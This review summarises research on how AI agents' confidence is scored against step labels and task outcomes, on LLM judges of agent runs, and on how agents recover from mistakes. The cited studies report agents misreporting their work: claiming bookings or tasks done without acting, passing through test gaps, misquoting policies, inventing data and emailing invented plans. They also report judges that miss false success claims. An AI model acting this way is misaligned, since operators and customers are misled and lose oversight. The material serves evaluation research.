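|---|---|---|
| No wrong step, task succeeded | 243 | 112 |
| No wrong step, task failed | 68 | 46 |
| At least one wrong step, task succeeded | 20 | 20 |
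| At least one wrong step, task failed | 181 | 238 |

For whole runs, the two verdicts agree about 83 percent of the time for Qwen and 84 percent for Llama. Most of the disagreements for Qwen are the 68 failed runs in which every step was labeled as passing. In those runs no step set the agent back, but it used up its 50 steps without finishing.

On average, the first wrong step came 35 percent of the way through a run for Qwen and 20 percent for Llama. In about six runs out of ten, the agent later got the remaining plan back to its length before the mistake. But only 10 percent of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8 percent of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that recovering from a mistake uses up steps the agent needs to finish the chore.

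That explanation is plausible, but the data allow others. Runs whose first mistake came early succeeded only 3 percent of the time for Qwen and 6 percent for Llama, although an early mistake leaves the most steps for a repair. Runs with a late first mistake did somewhat better, but there were only 18 for one model and 11 for the other. Measuring position as a fraction of the run's length may also produce some of the pattern, because it makes mistakes in failed runs look earlier. A mistake at step 10 falls halfway through a run that finishes at step 20, but only a fifth of the way through a run that never finishes, which lasts 50 steps. An early mistake may also be a sign of a hard game or a poor plan, and the run might have failed without it.

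### Which number predicts success?

An operator watching a run wants the number that best separates runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. Lin and colleagues compared several such numbers on the ALFWorld runs and introduced a score for the purpose, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is a point in a run where the evaluator reads the forecast. TC-ECE pairs the forecast at every checkpoint with the outcome of its run, then computes ECE over all the pairs. In these tests every step was a checkpoint, so TC-ECE is the ECE against inherited labels. The rule that picks the checkpoints must ignore the forecasts, because otherwise an agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would be choosing which of its forecasts were scored.

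The table gives TC-ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, in that order. The last row is a logistic regression fitted on other runs, with the number of steps the agent has taken as its only input.

| Signal | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.209 / 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.595 / 0.293 |
| Stated forecast, recalibrated | 0.008 / 0.196 / 0.549 | <0.001 / 0.098 / 0.498 |
| Product of action confidences so far | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.109 / 0.662 |
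| Step number alone | 0.021 / 0.168 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.089 / 0.768 |

The step number does better than the stated forecast on all three scores with both models, and the differences remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Llama's forecast has an AUROC of 0.293, so its failing steps tended to have higher forecasts than its successful ones, and ignoring the forecast would have been better than trusting it.

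The product of the action confidences ranks much better than the forecast, even though the agents were asked about the action and not the task. With Qwen it ranks about as well as the step number, probably because the product falls with almost every step and so partly tracks the step number.

Step count predicts the outcome here because failed runs are long. Qwen succeeded 96.7 percent of the time on the easiest type of chore, taking 16.3 steps on average, and 13.5 percent on the hardest, taking 46.1. These pooled AUROCs don't show whether the forecast can distinguish two runs at the same step. Similarly, in Hathidara's recorded ALFWorld runs, an untrained agent's stated forecast had an AUROC of 0.517, while a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787.

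Recalibration made Llama's TC-ECE almost perfect but left the forecast useless. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with an observed success rate and never maps a higher forecast to a lower rate. Llama's forecasts tended to be higher in failed runs, so the method assigned nearly every step the same value, 0.110, the share of steps in successful runs. An evaluator who looked only at TC-ECE would have ranked the recalibrated forecast first.

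### Short runs on HotpotQA

Lin and colleagues also scored forecasts on the 300 HotpotQA questions, where an agent looks up articles and then answers. They scored these forecasts only against the final outcome, because HotpotQA has no exact label for each search. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could take up to six steps and answered 65.7 percent of the questions correctly. Its forecasts had a TC-ECE of 0.125, which combines two large errors in opposite directions.

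| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached it | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean forecast | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

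Recalibrating all the forecasts together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but slightly worsened the overconfidence at the last two steps. Few runs last that long, so they hardly affect the pooled score, even though they are the runs in which an operator most needs a warning.

Computing ECE separately at each step and reporting the worst one does not reliably catch this, because small groups inflate ECE. The worst step had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled value for the stated forecasts, but the ratio was typically 2.2 when Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step. The signed gap is more useful because it shows the direction of the error and needs fewer runs.

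The step number was less useful here than in ALFWorld, since 201 of the 300 runs took exactly three steps. Its AUROC was 0.562, against 0.591 for the stated forecast, but its TC-ECE was also lower, at 0.046. Neither difference is statistically reliable. Giving the step-number baseline the total length of each run raised its AUROC to 0.645, but this improvement is misleading because the total length isn't known while the agent is working and partly reveals the outcome. Runs that took three steps succeeded 77.1 percent of the time, and runs that took all six succeeded 13.3 percent of the time.

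### Do the results hold for stronger models?

To test this, Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger commercial model. It answered 71.7 percent of the questions correctly, but its forecasts were worse calibrated than the smaller model's, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. They were too high at every step, by 0.245 early in a run and 0.608 late, although the late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. Most runs were too short for the step number to help, and its AUROC was 0.495. Both the stated forecast and the product of action confidences ranked runs better.

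Stronger models are also overconfident on longer tasks. In the SWE-bench Pro test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a 73 percent chance of success on average after finishing its patches, but 35 percent of them worked. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 61 percent, and 27 percent of its patches worked. The overconfident forecasts in the ALFWorld result therefore seem to extend well beyond small models, at least at the end of a run.

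The other half of the claim, that action confidence is too low, has much less support. The evidence comes from two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, tested in one game under one lenient label. Gemini also stated its action confidence on HotpotQA, but without step labels we can't tell whether it was too high or too low. Testing a strong model in an environment like ALFWorld, under both the lenient and the strict label, would show whether the opposite errors are common or specific to this setup.

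### One score for the whole response or one for each step

In ALFWorld, the agent answered two different questions, whereas *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) kept the question the same and changed how much of the response each score covered. A scorer either gave the whole response one score or scored each step separately. With separate scores, the response was flagged based on the step with the lowest confidence.

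The researchers used two datasets. The GSM8K math problems took about five steps each, and the agent had a calculator tool. CoQA consists of conversations about a text, with an average of 13.5 questions each. The agent was a version of Llama-3.2-11B they had fine-tuned on these tasks. GPT-5 labeled the agent's work by comparing it with reference solutions, and a manual check of 100 samples per dataset found more than 96 percent of the labels correct.

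GSM8K has labels for whether the reasoning steps are correct and for whether the final answer is correct, so the same confidences can be scored against both. The table gives the AUROC when the scorer rates the whole response, then the AUROC when it rates each step.

| Scorer | GSM8K, reasoning | GSM8K, final answer | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.556 / 0.546 | 0.560 / 0.559 | 0.502 / 0.624 |
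| Llama-3.2-11B as judge | 0.586 / 0.676 | 0.590 / 0.669 | 0.522 / 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 / 0.670 | 0.895 / 0.662 | 0.548 / 0.665 |
| Fine-tuned scorer | 0.843 / 0.907 | 0.869 / 0.872 | 0.689 / 0.952 |
| Token probabilities | 0.649 / 0.395 | 0.658 / 0.342 | 0.523 / 0.849 |
| Internal activations | 0.608 / 0.750 | 0.605 / 0.738 | 0.792 / 0.919 |

On CoQA, every method did better when it scored each step than when it scored the whole conversation. The best scorer, which Mavi and colleagues trained on labeled examples, improved from 0.689 to 0.952. When set to catch 90 percent of the errors, it wrongly flagged 73 percent of the correct cases if it scored whole conversations, but only 17 percent if it scored steps.

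CoQA suits step scoring because each answer can be checked against the text and the earlier conversation. A judge of the whole conversation has to find one wrong answer among about 13. The agent got 81.2 percent of the individual answers right but only 16.1 percent of the conversations, so most failed conversations consisted largely of correct answers. Step labels also give a trained scorer many more examples from the same data. But CoQA's questions are fixed in advance, so a wrong answer can't change what the agent faces next, as a wrong action can in ALFWorld.

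The size of the advantage on CoQA is uncertain. The paper proposes using the least trusted step to flag a response, but it is unclear whether the CoQA step results were computed that way or by scoring each answer separately. Judging a single answer is easier than judging a whole conversation, so if the answers were scored separately, the two numbers in each cell would not be directly comparable.

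On GSM8K the results were mixed. GPT-4.1-mini was much better at judging the whole solution, with an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.670 for single steps. Mavi and colleagues attribute this to its stronger reasoning, and it can probably check a finished solution by working the problem itself. A single line of arithmetic is harder to judge without knowing how the solution continues. Token probabilities performed much worse when scored by step, probably because the calculator's output changes what the model writes next.

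For the best scorer, the benefit of scoring each step depended on whether the same judgments were compared with the reasoning labels or the final answer. Against the reasoning labels, step scoring raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.907. Against the final answer, it raised AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.872 and worsened calibration, with an ECE of 0.144 for step scores and 0.075 for whole responses.

Mavi and colleagues also tested the trained step scorer on private data, in which the agent answered questions about patients' clinical notes. The scorer reached an AUROC of 0.940, but nobody else can check the result because the data are confidential.

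On GSM8K, the two targets differ most clearly on 60 of the 879 test problems, where the agent reached the right answer through flawed steps. In one, the agent invented ages for two people when the problem needed only the sum of their ages, and the sum came out right. The trained scorer flagged 36 of the 60 when it scored each step and 22 when it scored whole solutions. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 18 by step and 30 by whole solution. If the final answer is the target, every one of these flags counts as a false alarm.

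## How can correct steps end in failure, and flawed steps in success?

Before researchers began scoring agents, they had noticed right answers reached through flawed steps, like the 60 math solutions in the test by Mavi and colleagues. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one version of a language model to imitate full human solutions to GSM8K problems and rewarded another only for reaching the right answer. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3 and 23.5 percent of the time. Among the solutions with correct answers, human raters found a reasoning mistake in 11.4 percent of the first model's and 19.8 percent of the second's, although the raters disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. In one solution, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still computed the right number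 of face masks.

In these math problems, a solution with a flawed step can still reach the correct answer, but a solution whose steps are all correct can't fail, because the final answer is its last step. Uesato and colleagues expected steps and outcomes to agree more closely in math than in other domains, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Agents can also fail without taking an obviously wrong step, because they use tools that can break, work under step limits and have to follow rules.

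### Failures without an obvious wrong step

The simplest case is an action that the agent never takes. Suppose the booking agent finds the right flight, asks the traveler to confirm it, and then says the flight is booked without calling the booking tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action once the customer had agreed to it and then never issued the tool call. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that false claims of completion made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the parts of τ²-bench where only the agent can change the records. In the telecom part, where the customer also acts, the share was 3 percent.

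The outcome score reflects a missing action because the reservation doesn't exist. Step labels may not reflect it, since every tool call the agent made was correct. They show the failure only if the evaluator also labels the closing message, which is false, or uses the survival convention, under which the last label equals the outcome.

An agent can also take sensible steps toward the wrong goal. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Failed runs still changed the right files in 59 to 81 percent of cases. One bug in the web framework Django came from the way it represented a list of choices. An agent called OpenHands reproduced the bug but mistook it for a database problem, so it changed how Django queried the database and validated its fields. Those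 edits would have been reasonable for a database problem but did not fix the bug. The outcome score counts this run as a failure. Step labels show the mistake only if the labeler knows the bug's real cause, because a labeler who checks only whether each edit follows from the agent's plan would accept them all.

Sometimes an agent understands the problem but runs out of time. An agent called Prometheus worked on a bug in Pylint, a program that checks code for errors. It correctly concluded that Pylint was applying its list of ignored files too late, and it planned a suitable change. It then kept reading about the program's configuration options until it hit a limit, and never wrote the patch. The outcome score is again a failure. Much of the reading would also count as wrong under a strict step label, which requires progress. It would count as correct under a lenient one, as every step did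 in 68 of Qwen's failed ALFWorld runs.

Finally, a tool or the environment can fail. An agent may open a valid web address and get an error because the page is gone. If that page held the only copy of the answer, the task fails even though the agent chose well. Only the outcome score counts this failure against the agent. The agent's high confidence in opening the page was justified, but its forecast of task success should have dropped after the error.

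### Successes that contain a wrong step

The mildest flaw is an unnecessary but harmless step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk to test automatic judges. An agent there handled four cases without breaking any rule that a program could check, but it repeated a tool call in each. The outcome score ignores the repetition. A language model that checked every step flagged all four runs as faulty, which is too harsh if the extra call only took a second.

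In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench. For each bug, they merged several passing runs into a map of routes known to work, always leaving out the run they were scoring. A program then scored each run from 0 to 100, rewarding it for covering the steps on the map and for moving in a sensible order from exploring to editing to testing. The researchers call a run that passes the tests but scores below 47 a "lucky pass".

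Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 were lucky passes, or 10.7 percent.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| Short run with no testing | 19 |
| Valid route that the map did not contain | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 15 runs on valid routes are not lucky in the ordinary sense, and without them the share of passes that were lucky is 9.4 percent. The rate of lucky passes varies by model, from 0.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's passes to 23.2 percent of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 percent of its runs, but 18.7 percent of those passes were lucky.

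The same scores show that the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the work behind it. Every passing run gets 10 points for passing, so a lucky pass earned fewer than 37 points for its process. Of the failed runs, 54.9 percent earned at least 40, which is more than any lucky pass earned for its process. A program computes the score and no person labeled the steps, so it is weaker evidence than human judgment. Outcome scoring would treat all of these failed runs as worse than all of the lucky ones. It would also penalize an agent for being rightly unsure of its actions while it tried one patch after another, if the run passed.

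Benchmarks can also add luck to the outcome. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the action never ran and the agent could pass by accident.

An agent can also break a rule that the final check doesn't cover. A support agent might refund the correct amount without first confirming that the customer is eligible. The database ends up in the right state, so the run passes. A step label based on the written procedure marks the refund as wrong. This matters to an operator because an agent that keeps skipping the eligibility step will eventually refund a customer who isn't eligible.

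To estimate how often this happens, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check successful τ-bench runs against six requirements. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe that policy truthfully, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They call a success that violates any of these corrupt. About 27 percent of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 76 percent of Mistral-Large-3's in retail and 78 percent in airline service. Counting only clean successes in retail put Mistral behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, as Mistral's success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.16 and Kimi's from 0.61 to 0.27.

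The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94 percent of them. Many of the violations were false statements. Misquoted policies and invented or miscalculated data made up 55 percent of Mistral's violations. The outcome check misses these, and so would an evaluator who labels only tool calls.

### AgentProcessBench

Measuring how often step correctness and task outcome disagree requires people to label every step of whole runs. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for 1,000 trajectories containing 8,509 agent steps, counting each message from the agent as one step. The tasks came from four benchmarks, 50 from each: HotpotQA, GAIA, τ²-bench and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls tools correctly over several turns. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, the smaller of which has four billion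 parameters, each attempted every task.

Each step receives one of three labels:

- **+1** means the step is correct and moves the task forward.
- **0** means the step is reasonable but has little or no effect, such as a redundant restatement or a request to a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1** means the step is wrong or harmful. Examples are misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

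Fan and colleagues included the neutral label to avoid penalizing the exploration agents often need to learn how an environment works. An evaluator who uses this dataset to score calibration has to decide whether a neutral step counts as correct.

The labels also follow an error-propagation rule, under which every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If the booking agent searches the wrong date, fetches the fare rules for the flight it found, and then pays for the flight, all three steps get −1. Fetching the fare rules gets −1 even though it was a reasonable step for an agent that hadn't noticed the wrong date. An agent that overlooks one early mistake can therefore look overconfident at many steps.

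The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and they had to pass a test. Two of them labeled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.767, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

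Pilot studies had shown that people labeled the complex tasks inconsistently, so the annotators could see the official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. Their final labels matched each model's on only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of steps, which suggests they did not simply copy them. A separate group relabeled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06 percent of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, though the five-point drop in agreement means they may also have influenced some labels.

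The next table shows how the labels are distributed in failed and successful runs.

| Benchmark and outcome | Runs | Mean steps | Correct | Neutral | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, failed | 89 | 5.2 | 25.5% | 9.9% | 64.6% |
| HotpotQA, succeeded | 161 | 2.7 | 82.3% | 3.7% | 14.0% |
| GAIA, failed | 167 | 7.8 | 27.1% | 10.2% | 62.6% |
| GAIA, succeeded | 83 | 4.0 | 80.9% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
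| BFCL, failed | 148 | 9.6 | 64.3% | 3.9% | 31.9% |
| BFCL, succeeded | 102 | 11.5 | 91.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-bench, failed | 124 | 15.8 | 47.3% | 4.7% | 48.0% |
| τ²-bench, succeeded | 126 | 12.6 | 89.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% |

On BFCL, nearly two thirds of the steps in failed runs were correct. Successful runs contained mistakes on every benchmark, and on τ²-bench they averaged about one incorrect step each. Weighting these shares by run length suggests that, overall, labels inherited from the run's outcome would contradict the experts on roughly 31 percent of steps if neutral steps count as incorrect, and roughly 34 percent if they count as correct. Most of the contradictions are correct steps in failed runs.

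These figures let us calculate how much the wrong target can change an agent's score. An agent that gave a confidence of 1 to every step the experts call correct and 0 to every other step would get a perfect Brier score of 0 against the experts' labels. Against inherited labels it would get about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving a confidence of 0.5.

Fan and colleagues take the high share of incorrect steps in failed runs as a sign that failures come from accumulated mistakes more than from one wrong action. Their labeling rule makes this hard to judge, because a single early mistake can cause a series of later steps to be labeled −1. On HotpotQA and GAIA, the first mistake often came at the first step, from a malformed tool call or an unworkable search plan. On τ²-bench it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request.

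### A weak agent that stops early

The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, which left it less time to make further mistakes.

Suppose two agents fail the same hard task, and both state a confidence of 0.7 at every step.

| | Steps taken | Correct steps | Step accuracy | Signed gap, step labels | Signed gap, outcome |
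|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up early | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.03 | +0.70 |
| Keeps trying | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | +0.28 | +0.70 |

Scored against the step labels, the agent that gives up looks almost perfectly calibrated and the persistent one looks badly overconfident, although both reported the same confidence and neither finished the task. The persistent agent may also complete some tasks that the other abandons. Comparisons of agents by step scores therefore need to include success rates and run lengths, because an agent may score well by quitting.

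### What a judge misses when it sees only the answer

Expert labels are too slow for monitoring live agents, so operators often have a language model judge each run. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of individual steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the experts on 81.6 percent of steps and correctly located the first mistake in 65.8 percent of runs. On BFCL, a judge that called every step correct would match about 76 percent of the labels, and 17 of the 20 models did worse.

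Many operators show the judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi tested what such a judge can detect. In his test, a scripted support agent handles every case correctly. A program then copies the run, inserts one fault and replays it, so each faulty run has a correct counterpart. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Four of the types, such as issuing a refund without the eligibility check, leave the final reply unchanged.

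A 14-billion-parameter judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults of these four types. It flagged the correct twins exactly as often because its input was the same in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates, which he calls paired discrimination and which was zero here. When he reran the test on newer software, the judge flagged only 20 to 26 percent of the same faults, and the difference was still zero.

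The same model did far better when it saw all the steps and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions also mattered, since paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. The step-checking judge's stated confidence in its verdicts was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.253 for the judge that saw only the reply. However, three quarters of the test runs were faulty, so neither ECE would hold for ordinary traffic.

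The step-checking judge often missed one type of fault, which adds an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. It caught one wording of the promise all eight times, but the other three wordings only once in 42 runs.

The step-checking judge also struggled with missing actions. Mohammadi used the same 14-billion-parameter model as the agent on 60 cases, and his automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of them. In the seven it passed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had settled the case. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks, compared with four for the step-checking judge. These are small numbers from one simulated desk where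 the agent and the judge were the same model.

In a larger test, Advani also found that judges relied on confident closing language and did not verify whether the records had changed. Across five judge models and five prompting strategies, some of which included the full task specification, no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting false claims of success on τ²-bench. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it needs training on runs whose true outcome is already known.

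## How often do agents repair their mistakes, and how does each score treat that?

Suppose the booking agent reaches a page with five unlabeled buttons, one of which adds a checked bag. It clicks one with a confidence of 0.2, and a seat map opens. The agent closes the map, finds the right button on a later try, adds the bag and completes the booking. The first click was wrong, so its step label is 0 and the squared error is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The task succeeded, so the label inherited from the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

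Neither number comes from a mistake in scoring. The agent was right to doubt the button, so its action confidence deserves the good score. But 0.2 would have been a terrible forecast for the booking, because a wrong button cost only a click or two. Let c be the chance that the action is correct, s the chance of finishing the task after a correct action, and r the chance of finishing it after a wrong one. A calibrated forecast made just before the action is then

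f = c·s + (1 − c)·r

If an agent's action has a 0.2 chance of being correct, and the agent completes the task with probability s = 0.95 after a correct action and r = 0.90 after a wrong one, the forecast f of task success should be 0.91. An action confidence of 0.2 and a forecast of 0.91 are then both right. If a wrong button instead confirmed a nonrefundable purchase, r would be 0 and the forecast should be 0.19, almost the same as the action confidence. The two numbers are close when wrong actions usually make the task fail and correct ones usually lead to success.

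Under the survival convention, which counts repairable mistakes as correct, the squared error is again 0.64. How much the two targets differ in practice depends on how often agents repair their mistakes.

### Mistakes that agents repair quickly

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked the errors in 1,259 recorded runs and checked whether the agent fixed each one without help. In 986 of the runs, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 did tasks in desktop applications and a browser. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 worked on websites. The study defines an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, such as a click in the wrong field, a misread requirement or a loop that makes no progress. For each error, the annotators wrote down what would show that it was fixed, and the error counts as repaired from the first step where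 that appears. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked every one, although the researchers could see the models' answers.

The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors. They repaired 54.8 percent of the errors on the desktop tasks and 32.8 percent of those on the websites. The web figure may be too low, because those recordings contain no screenshots and some repairs may have left no evidence. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. In one run, the agent typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's search form. It noticed at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent gave no clear sign of noticing the error.

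Newer models may be better at repairing their mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 percent of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was about as large on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, so it doesn't come from Sonnet 4.5 making its mistakes on easier tasks.

Agents also often repair their mistakes at the command line. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, in which seven models each ran in three agent programs. A language model drafted the annotations, and people checked and finalized them. Of the 610 successful runs, 71 percent contained at least one error that the agent overcame. In ALFWorld, under the lenient step label, that share was 8 percent for Qwen and 15 percent for Llama.

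Successful repairs at the command line took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit the effort they spend on a repair. But a limit near the median would stop many repairs that would have succeeded, because about half of the successful ones take at least that long. Failed attempts may also last longer simply because they end only when the agent gives up or runs out of steps.

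Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74 percent) as in failed ones (72 percent). When signals appeared, agents acted on at least one in 92 percent of the successful runs, but in only 37 percent of the failed runs before the point where the annotators judged that recovery was no longer possible.

### Mistakes that agents leave in place

In each failed command-line run, the annotators marked the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure, and the point of no return, after which the agent never got back on course. The median failed run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7. The median gap between the two was one step.

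One agent, running GPT-5, tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first visible error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. The annotators placed the point of no return at step 6, although moving the files would presumably still have worked then. Zhao and colleagues stress that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery.

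To find out whether an agent could still have recovered, you have to let it continue from the mistake again. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-Recovery* with 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents, on tasks that chain together several smaller ones across applications. In each run, people located the root cause, the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. The researchers then restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after that action. The same agent continued for up to 100 more steps, with the earlier steps as its history and no warning that anything was wrong.

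The table gives two percentages for four of the agents. The first is how often the agent recognized a problem in the earlier work, as judged by a language model. The second is how often it completed the task in at least one of three tries.

| Steps since the root cause | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
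| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

Noticing the error seldom led to repairing it. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed most often five steps after the root cause, at 44.0 percent, and completed none of those tasks. Averaged over the six agents, runs passed the final check 15.6 percent of the time when the agent noticed the error and 12.2 percent when it didn't. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the damaged files or records as they were, or fixed only some of the consequences.

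The size of that gap is uncertain. The judge read only the first three passages of the agent's reasoning, so an agent that noticed later counts as not having noticed. The pass rates also seem to come from a different check than the table does. One agent passed 34.7 percent of its runs when it noticed and 31.1 percent when it didn't, yet no agent completed more than 25.5 percent of tasks at any distance, even with three tries.

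Even after training, agents notice errors far more often than they recover from them. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one of the open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of agents repairing earlier errors. On its own failures, the model then noticed errors 35.2 percent of the time, up from 19.9 percent, and completed the task 1.9 percent of the time, up from 0.2 percent. An operator who sees an agent remark on an earlier error therefore has a reason to step in, because the remark is only weak evidence that the agent will fix it.

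### Why the rates differ

The fourth study, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026), measures recovery against the steps a human took. Shahnovsky and Dror recorded their steps as they completed 794 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. They then ran two agents built on GPT-4o-mini, one that chose each action as it went and one that wrote a full plan first. An agent deviates when its step doesn't match the human's next step, and it recovers when a later step matches one of the human's upcoming steps. Averaged over tasks, the step-by-step agent recovered from 36 percent of its deviations and the planning agent from 31 percent.

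Under this definition, many deviations aren't mistakes. In the paper's example, the agent scrolls down a page, which counts as a deviation because the human clicked a category instead. An agent that takes a different but valid route to the end may never match the human's steps again, so the metric can record a failure to recover even though the agent made no mistake.

| Study | Error | Repair | Result |
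|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Incorrect state that may lead to failure | Evidence that the problem is gone | 54.8% of desktop errors, 32.8% of web errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | Problematic step | Return to a path that succeeds | In 71% of successful runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Earliest harmful action the agent never undid | Whole task completed on a new try | At most 25.5% of restored states |
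| Shahnovsky and Dror | Step that differs from the human's | Return to the human's route | 36% and 31% of deviations |

These percentages also have different denominators, so one agent could produce very different values. Suppose it attempts ten tasks and succeeds at four. Three of the successes contain one mistake each, which the agent repaired. All six failures contain one mistake it left in place, and three of them also contain one it repaired. The agent has repaired six of its 12 mistakes (50 percent), and three of its four successful runs (75 percent) contain a repair. If researchers restart it from the six unrepaired mistakes and it completes one task, its success rate from those restarts is 17 percent. That rate should be lower than the share of all mistakes repaired, because it covers only mistakes the agent has already failed to fix once.

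Whether an agent can repair a mistake also depends on the environment, because some actions can't be undone. In one of the runs collected by Hu and colleagues, GPT 5.5 had to summarize a document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It invented a work plan and a deadline without opening the document, then sent them. In another, an agent miscounted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. Each mistake was easy to fix until the agent sent the email or placed the order.

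A mistake can also stay hidden for many steps. In the computer-use failures, the first clear evidence of a mistake appeared a median of 17 steps after the root cause. When evidence did appear, it came only at the last step 60 percent of the time. Many of the desktop errors in *When to Intervene?* were visible almost at once, which helps explain why agents fixed them so fast.

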